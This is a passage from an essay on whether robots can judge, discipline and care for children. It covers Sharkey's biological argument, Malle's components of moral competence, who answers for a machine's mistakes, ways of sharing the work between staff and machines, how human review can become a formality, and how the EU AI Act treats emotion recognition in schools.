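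To act well at the roadside, a robot would need to know where the girl is heading, how fast she and the cars are moving, and whether an adult is holding her. It would also need to know that it could stop her without hurting her or pushing her into the road. It wouldn't need to know why she was running. To decide about the doughnut, it would need to know her medical history, what her parents allow, and perhaps whether it was her birthday.

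A robot also needs a threshold for using force, and the obvious way to set one leads to trouble even with traffic. Suppose it restrains a child whenever:

probability of harm × seriousness of harm > cost of restraining her

If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as being grabbed by mistake, the robot should grab the girl whenever the chance of a collision is above 1 in 10,000. The chance might stay above that for her whole walk home beside a busy road, so the robot would never let go of her arm. Parents hold a three-year-old's hand like this, but they gradually stop, because an older child has to learn to manage roads and because being held all the time is worse than being held once. The formula leaves out both reasons unless somebody adds them. It would also let the girl keep her doughnut, unless its designers had it add up the harm from every doughnut she might eat in the next ten years.

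*Assistive robots for the social management of health* (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020) describes research with people caring for relatives with dementia. The carers found it hard to restrict someone they loved, and wanted a robot to act as a neutral third party that would make the person take medicine, exercise or stop eating unhealthy things. Parents who are tired of arguing about sweets could easily want the doughnut robot for the same reason. But a girl who argues with her father about a doughnut can sometimes change his mind, and if he refuses, he has to give her a reason and put up with her being cross with him.

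## Moral competence, feeling and responsibility

A father who takes a doughnut away from his daughter usually minds when she is cross with him, but a robot wouldn't. Sharkey suspects that a machine without feelings also can't learn to judge well. Her fifth premise is that training won't give machines the moral understanding they lack, because that understanding may depend on the biology of caring.

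### What a competent judge can do

Moral competence is the set of abilities someone needs to recognise, judge, act on and explain moral matters. Malle divides it into five components, and Sharkey measures existing robots against them. For Ruth's fallen tower, the components would look roughly like this.

| Component | What it involves | When the tower falls |
|---|---|---|
| Moral vocabulary | Words for norms, for breaking them and for responding | Knowing what "unfair", "on purpose" and "sorry" mean |
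| A system of norms | Knowing what people may do, and where | Knowing that children may knock down their own towers but not other people's |
| Moral cognition and affect | Noticing that someone broke a norm and judging how much to blame them, in people usually with some feeling | Working out whether Oscar meant to do it |
| Decision and action | Choosing a response and carrying it out | Comforting Ruth and getting Oscar to help rebuild |
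| Communication | Explaining a judgement and listening to objections | Telling Oscar why, and backing down if he shows that he tripped |

In a later version, Malle and Scheutz call norms and vocabulary the constituents of moral competence, and judgement, action and communication its activities. Language models are much stronger on the constituents, having learned the vocabulary and a great many norms from text. The studies of classroom and home recordings give little reason to trust them to work out what Oscar was doing. They also produce fluent explanations of their decisions, but these may not give the real causes.

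Malle argues in Robohub that a robot with a limited role needs fewer norms. A robot in a care home, for example, does not need to know how to behave in a kindergarten. Limiting the role helps with a machine that plays a counting game, but less with one in charge of a nursery, which may have to deal with a stolen hat and a question about a dead hamster in the same morning.

Competence is more than producing the right output. A machine that ignored every fallen tower would often be right, because towers often fall by accident, but it would also ignore the one Oscar knocked over to make Ruth cry.

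Competence is also less than full moral agency, which in Moor's scheme belongs to beings with consciousness and free will, such as adult humans. Malle doesn't think a competent robot would need free will, but it would need to be able to receive blame and take it into account next time. *Robot Morality* objects that Malle's components are so closely tied to our ordinary idea of a person that anyone who ascribes them to a machine has to ask whether the machine is a person too. Noel Sharkey has a more practical worry. He calls words such as "ethical" "linguistic Trojan horses" because once people accept them, they assume the machine has the human abilities that usually go with them.

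### Whether judging well requires caring

In *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, Sharkey (2017) sets out the biological argument in more detail than in her survey of moral machines.

1. Mammals look after themselves, and feel pain or anxiety when something threatens them.
2. Brain chemicals such as oxytocin and vasopressin extend this concern to their young and other close kin.
3. Social mammals also enjoy approval and suffer when others shun them, so they learn the practices of their group.
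4. Human morality grew out of this caring, together with the abilities to understand other minds and to solve social problems.
5. A robot has no living body and cares about nothing, including itself.

So a robot lacks the basis for a moral sense.

Sharkey applies Churchland's account of mammals to robots. She points out that a robot feels no pain or anxiety if someone removes one of its wheels, so it has no concern for itself that could extend to a child. A programmer could make the robot behave as if it cared, but that appearance would come from the programmer.

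The account of how mammals came to have morality may be right without supporting the conclusion, because there could be other ways to acquire it. Children learn to talk from people who love them, but language models write good sentences without having had a childhood. Moral judgement may differ from grammar in this respect, but anyone who makes that argument has to explain how.

Sharkey also mentions an experiment in which capuchin monkeys refused to cooperate after seeing another monkey get a better treat for the same work. She takes this as evidence that other mammals have a sense of justice. But a monkey that objects to getting a worse treat isn't judging fairly between two others, as a teacher has to do with Oscar and Ruth. Moving from objecting to unfair treatment of oneself to judging fairly between others may depend on reasoning as much as on feeling.

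The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that people can make moral judgements without empathy, in the sense of feeling what another person feels. He also argues that empathy is biased and doesn't motivate people much. Psychopaths lack empathy and reason badly about morality, but they also feel little guilt and are indifferent to punishment, so their case doesn't show that a lack of empathy causes the bad reasoning. This is only a partial objection to Sharkey, though, because Prinz thinks moral judgement does require emotions such as anger and disapproval, which machines presumably lack as well.

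Malle thinks that a robot could identify broken norms without any emotion. He also thinks it would need less empathy than people do, because empathy helps people resist selfish impulses, which a properly built robot would not have.

The argument is easier to judge if we separate the three things caring does for a teacher. Caring helps her notice things, such as Ruth going quiet, and makes her want to act on them. It also makes her feel bad when she has told off the wrong child, so she takes more care the next day.

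Researchers can measure how much a machine can notice without caring. The newest models already track the morally relevant features of written cases fairly well, and nobody has had to settle whether the models feel anything to establish this. If Malle is right, a designer might supply the motive. Learning from mistakes is harder. Keith Miller and colleagues, whom Sharkey cites, say that a machine makes ethical decisions only if it is open to a kind of self-doubt, which requires it to sense the world, assess how acceptable the situation is, and reprogram itself to do better. Winfield's robots kept no record of past rescues and could not do this. A robot childminder that stored the parents' corrections would do some of it without feeling regret.

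So the biological argument gives some reason to doubt that a machine could be a good person, but much less reason to expect it to judge badly. The evidence that machines misread live scenes is a better reason to expect bad judgement. Feeling matters more to what a machine's praise or rebuke means to a child than to how well the machine judges, and Sharkey's doubts about that meaning are harder to answer.

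### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose a robot makes Oscar sit by himself for knocking over the tower, when in fact he tripped. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) argues that a robot could in principle be responsible for what it does, even though it feels nothing. Like Strawson, Gogoshin starts from how people hold one another responsible.

1. A responsible agent is one that our practices of praise and blame suit.
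2. People can't see one another's motives, so praise and blame mostly follow behaviour. When somebody does the right thing, hardly anyone asks why.
3. Praise and blame also work mainly on behaviour, by making right conduct pleasant and wrong conduct unpleasant.
4. So what responsibility requires is the capacity to behave reliably as moral norms demand.

A robot with that capacity would therefore be responsible.

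Gogoshin illustrates the third step with a man who has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment gives him a reason to keep his promises in future, but it isn't the reason breaking this promise was wrong. He may therefore learn to behave better without better understanding why he was wrong. People need to be sensitive to blame to learn this way, whereas a robot could be designed to be just as reliable.

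The claim about motives is the weak point. In the experiment with the early telephone call, people blamed a deliberate act far more than an accidental one with the same result. Gogoshin accepts that people look harder at motives after someone has done wrong, but thinks they usually settle for superficial evidence. That may well be true of a busy teacher, but it shows only that people often misjudge motives, not that motives don't matter to responsibility.

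Even Gogoshin's standard would be demanding for a machine in charge of children. Teachers shouldn't blame a child for an accident, and a machine can't follow that norm reliably unless it can reliably recognise accidents. Gogoshin leaves others to find out whether robots can comply with moral norms in practice.

Gogoshin also concedes that a robot can't feel guilty, suffer from a punishment or receive forgiveness in the ordinary sense. People who blamed it might only be making it a scapegoat. Gogoshin replies that an agent can be responsible even if blaming it is pointless. But Oscar's parents would probably want an apology from somebody who meant it, and some assurance that it wouldn't happen again.

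Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, would hold the people behind the robot responsible. A landmine can go off long after the soldiers who laid it have left, but they are still responsible for the explosion, along with the people who designed it. Johnson thinks this would remain true even if the mine could assess its surroundings and decide whether to explode, because people would have written the rules for that decision. She and Miller call such devices "human-tethered". In their comparison, a person who holds a door open for someone carrying a parcel deserves some credit, but a sensor that opens it automatically doesn't.

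Sharkey agrees with them, and adds that training a robot instead of programming it makes no difference, because somebody still chose the training and decided to deploy the robot. This seems right, and it is compatible with much of what Gogoshin says, since even if a robot were responsible, that wouldn't excuse the people who deployed it.

It doesn't settle which people are responsible, however. One company trained the language model, another built the robot, the head teacher bought it, and the class teacher left the room. Each of them could blame one of the others. A school would need to name the person responsible for such a machine's decisions before letting it make any.

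### Building better machines or keeping them out

Sharkey's two policies are to keep developing robots with some ethical ability, and to keep robots out of roles that need it. Wendell Wallach supports the first. He expects engineers to test moral machines and discover where they fail because they lack emotions or insight into other minds.

Sharkey isn't convinced. She says developers would rather demonstrate a machine's strengths than look for its limits, and that the limits are usually obvious anyway. For example, nobody needs to test whether a robot built to keep other robots out of a hole can also stop them from running out of power, or to leave children with a robot nanny for long periods to find out that this is bad for them.

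She has a point about developers, but other people can run the tests, as Common Sense Media did with AI-written behaviour plans. The limits of language models are much less obvious than those of Winfield's robot. Nobody could have worked out from a model's design how it would judge pupils from immigrant families. Testing has therefore become more important since Sharkey wrote. But researchers can do a lot of it with recordings and written cases, without putting a machine in charge of anyone. A government could therefore sensibly adopt both policies.

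Sharkey has another reason for not letting machines decide whether to punish or restrain children. Heyns held that when someone's life is at stake, that person has a right to a decision by another human being, and Sharkey would extend this argument to other decisions that restrict people's freedom. If there is such a right, even a robot that never made a mistake would violate it by making the decision. Such a right is plausible when a pupil might be expelled, but hard to believe in when a gate locks automatically because a toddler is heading for the road, so it would need limits that Sharkey doesn't supply.

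### Four ways to share the work

A policy of keeping machines out of a role is clear only if the role is well defined. Malle hopes that people and robots will each do what they do best and serve as "a reality check" on each other. There are at least four ways to arrange this.

| Arrangement | What the machine does when the tower falls | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| It records | Saves a clip of what happened | Accurate sensors, and limits on who sees the clip and for how long |
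| It advises | Suggests to the teacher that Oscar may have tripped | Fair suggestions, and a teacher who feels free to ignore them |
| It acts, and an adult reviews | Tells Oscar to help rebuild, and reports this to the teacher | Decisions that the teacher can undo, and time to check them |
| It is in charge | Deals with both children, and nobody checks | All five components of moral competence, and a person who answers for the result |

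Most of Sharkey's argument is about the last arrangement in the table, and it is weaker when applied to those above it. Recording what Oscar did doesn't require knowing what he intended. But a machine that only records can still do harm if it records some children more than others, or if teachers treat a clip as the whole story when it leaves out the preceding five minutes.

A machine needs more competence to give advice, because a suggestion can change how a teacher sees a child. Common Sense Media recommends against AI-written behaviour plans, even though a teacher decides whether to use them. Advice is safer when the teacher can compare it with what she saw herself.

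### How a review becomes a formality

An adult's review of a machine's decisions can easily become a formality that adds little human judgement. If a machine makes 120 decisions about a class in a day, and a teacher needs two minutes to watch each clip and form a view, checking them all would take her four hours. If she has time for only 12 and approves the rest unseen, and 6 of the 120 are wrong, she will on average see fewer than one of the mistakes, but the school's records will show that a teacher approved every decision.

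A teacher reviewing the machine's decisions faces other problems besides lack of time. She sees only what the machine recorded, so she can't spot what it missed. She also sees its verdict before she has formed her own. Approving it takes one click, while overruling it may mean writing an explanation. After weeks of sensible decisions, she has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Omnilert's staff, for example, confirmed the software's false alert that Taki Allen had a gun.

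A review can also come too late. By the time the teacher learns that the robot has told Oscar off, he and the other children have already heard it. She can apologise to him, but she can't undo the telling-off as she could a mark in a register. This arrangement therefore suits decisions that can wait or that an adult can reverse, such as adding an incident to a child's file.

A school could test whether staff are really reviewing the machine's decisions by adding a few deliberately wrong ones each month and counting how many the staff catch. It could also ask teachers to judge some clips before they see the machine's decision. How often staff overrule the machine is less informative, because a figure close to zero could mean either that the machine is excellent or that staff aren't checking its decisions.

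### Standing in for a parent

When parents leave a child at school, the staff take over part of the parents' job. Lawyers say the staff act *in loco parentis*, in the place of a parent. In Williams v Eady, an English case of 1893, the court expected a schoolmaster to look after his boys as a careful father would. Later courts have given more weight to what a reasonable teacher can do with a whole class. The law differs between countries, but the basic duty is to take reasonable care.

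This duty fits a machine badly, partly because nobody can turn "reasonable care" into a full list of tasks. It may include noticing that a child has stopped eating lunch, or that she doesn't want to go home with the man who has come to collect her. A manufacturer, by contrast, normally promises that its product will do specified things.

Someone also has to owe the duty of care. A machine can't be a defendant in court or lose its job. If a school leaves a class with a robot and a child gets hurt, the question is whether the school took reasonable care, which includes whether it was reasonable to rely on the robot. Schools already rely on fences and smoke alarms to help keep children safe. The problem arises when a machine replaces the adult who would have noticed the dangers that fences and alarms don't cover.

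A careful parent puts the child first, and it isn't obvious that a robot would. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz imagine a robot playing a hand-clapping game with a child in the family's living room. The child makes a mistake and pushes the robot in frustration, and the parent angrily pulls the child away. The robot recognises that the child is upset, puts a game on its chest screen and invites the child to sit on its warm lap.

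The robot was kind, in a way, but it rewarded the child just after the parent showed that pushing was wrong. Its designers have given it other aims too, since it plays the company's jingle when it gives a high five. Arnold and Scheutz ask whether such a robot works for the person in front of it, for whoever bought it or for the wider community. A teacher can face similar conflicts, but parents can ask her about them and complain if they don't like the answer.

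Parents may reasonably accept one arrangement and refuse another. In a 2012 Eurobarometer survey, 60% of people in the European Union wanted to ban robots from caring for children, older people or disabled people, while 34% wanted to ban them from education. The survey is old, and few respondents had ever talked to a machine that could hold a conversation. More recent reactions are mixed. A humanoid in one American city's schools met a backlash, while parents and educators in the Cambridge study had hopes for talking toys. Neither case shows whether people would let a machine discipline a child. A useful survey would include separate questions about recording, advising, acting and being in charge. It would also need to cover what should happen when some parents in a class agree and others don't, because a robot in the room affects every child there.

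### What European law allows

In 2017 Sharkey observed that, apart from laws on neglect, no legislation explicitly stopped people from leaving children in the care of robots. The European Union has since passed the AI Act, which restricts some of what such robots might do in schools.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* explains that the ban covers emotions such as anger, sadness and shame when a system infers them from biometric data, which are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as the face or voice. The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which EPALE's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices in Education* also describes. A school might argue that the safety exception covers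 detecting anger to prevent fights, and whether it does would depend on how narrowly courts read "safety".

*Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes a surprisingly broad example, a system that monitors the attention of students or teachers. This sounds very like the system that analysed video of university classrooms. A robot like Miroki, which recognises facial expressions, would probably also fall under the ban if a European school used it to infer how pupils felt. According to *Teaching without emotions*, a system's use depends on how people rely on it in practice, including foreseeable misuse. A company therefore couldn't avoid the ban just by selling the same product for another purpose.

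However, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the ban doesn't cover all emotion recognition. It would apply to a school using a robot in this way, but not to a family doing so at home. It apparently wouldn't cover software that guessed a pupil's mood from a typed message, without biometric data. The ban also concerns emotions, not intentions. A system might infer that Oscar pushed the tower on purpose without inferring that he was angry, though in practice the two would be hard to separate.

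For other uses, the Act has a category of high-risk systems, which are legal but carry extra duties. Media & Learning (2026) reproduces the list for education, which has four entries:

- deciding on admission or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating what they have learned
- assessing what level of education they should get
- monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

The list therefore includes software that watches for cheating in an exam but not software that watches for hitting in the playground. One reason for including the listed uses, given in Recital 56 of the Act, is that they may determine the course of a person's education and career. A single telling-off rarely does that, but a long record of them might if a school used it to decide where a pupil could study. A playground system could still count as high-risk under another heading, such as the one for biometric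 systems.

An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, which can include toys, has until 2 August 2028. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the reasons included delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The amendment kept the ban on inferring emotions in schools and added bans on AI-generated sexual imagery.

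The European Commission has also updated its guidelines for teachers, which include questions about human oversight for schools to consider. Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* quotes Roxana Mînzatu, a vice-president of the Commission, who calls teachers "uniquely placed to act as ethical guardians for their students". The guidelines aren't binding, but the postponed duties would be. Those duties include designing high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, overrule them and watch for their own tendency to trust them too much. A school that buys exam-monitoring software before December 2027 will have to make sure for itself that its staff can do these things.
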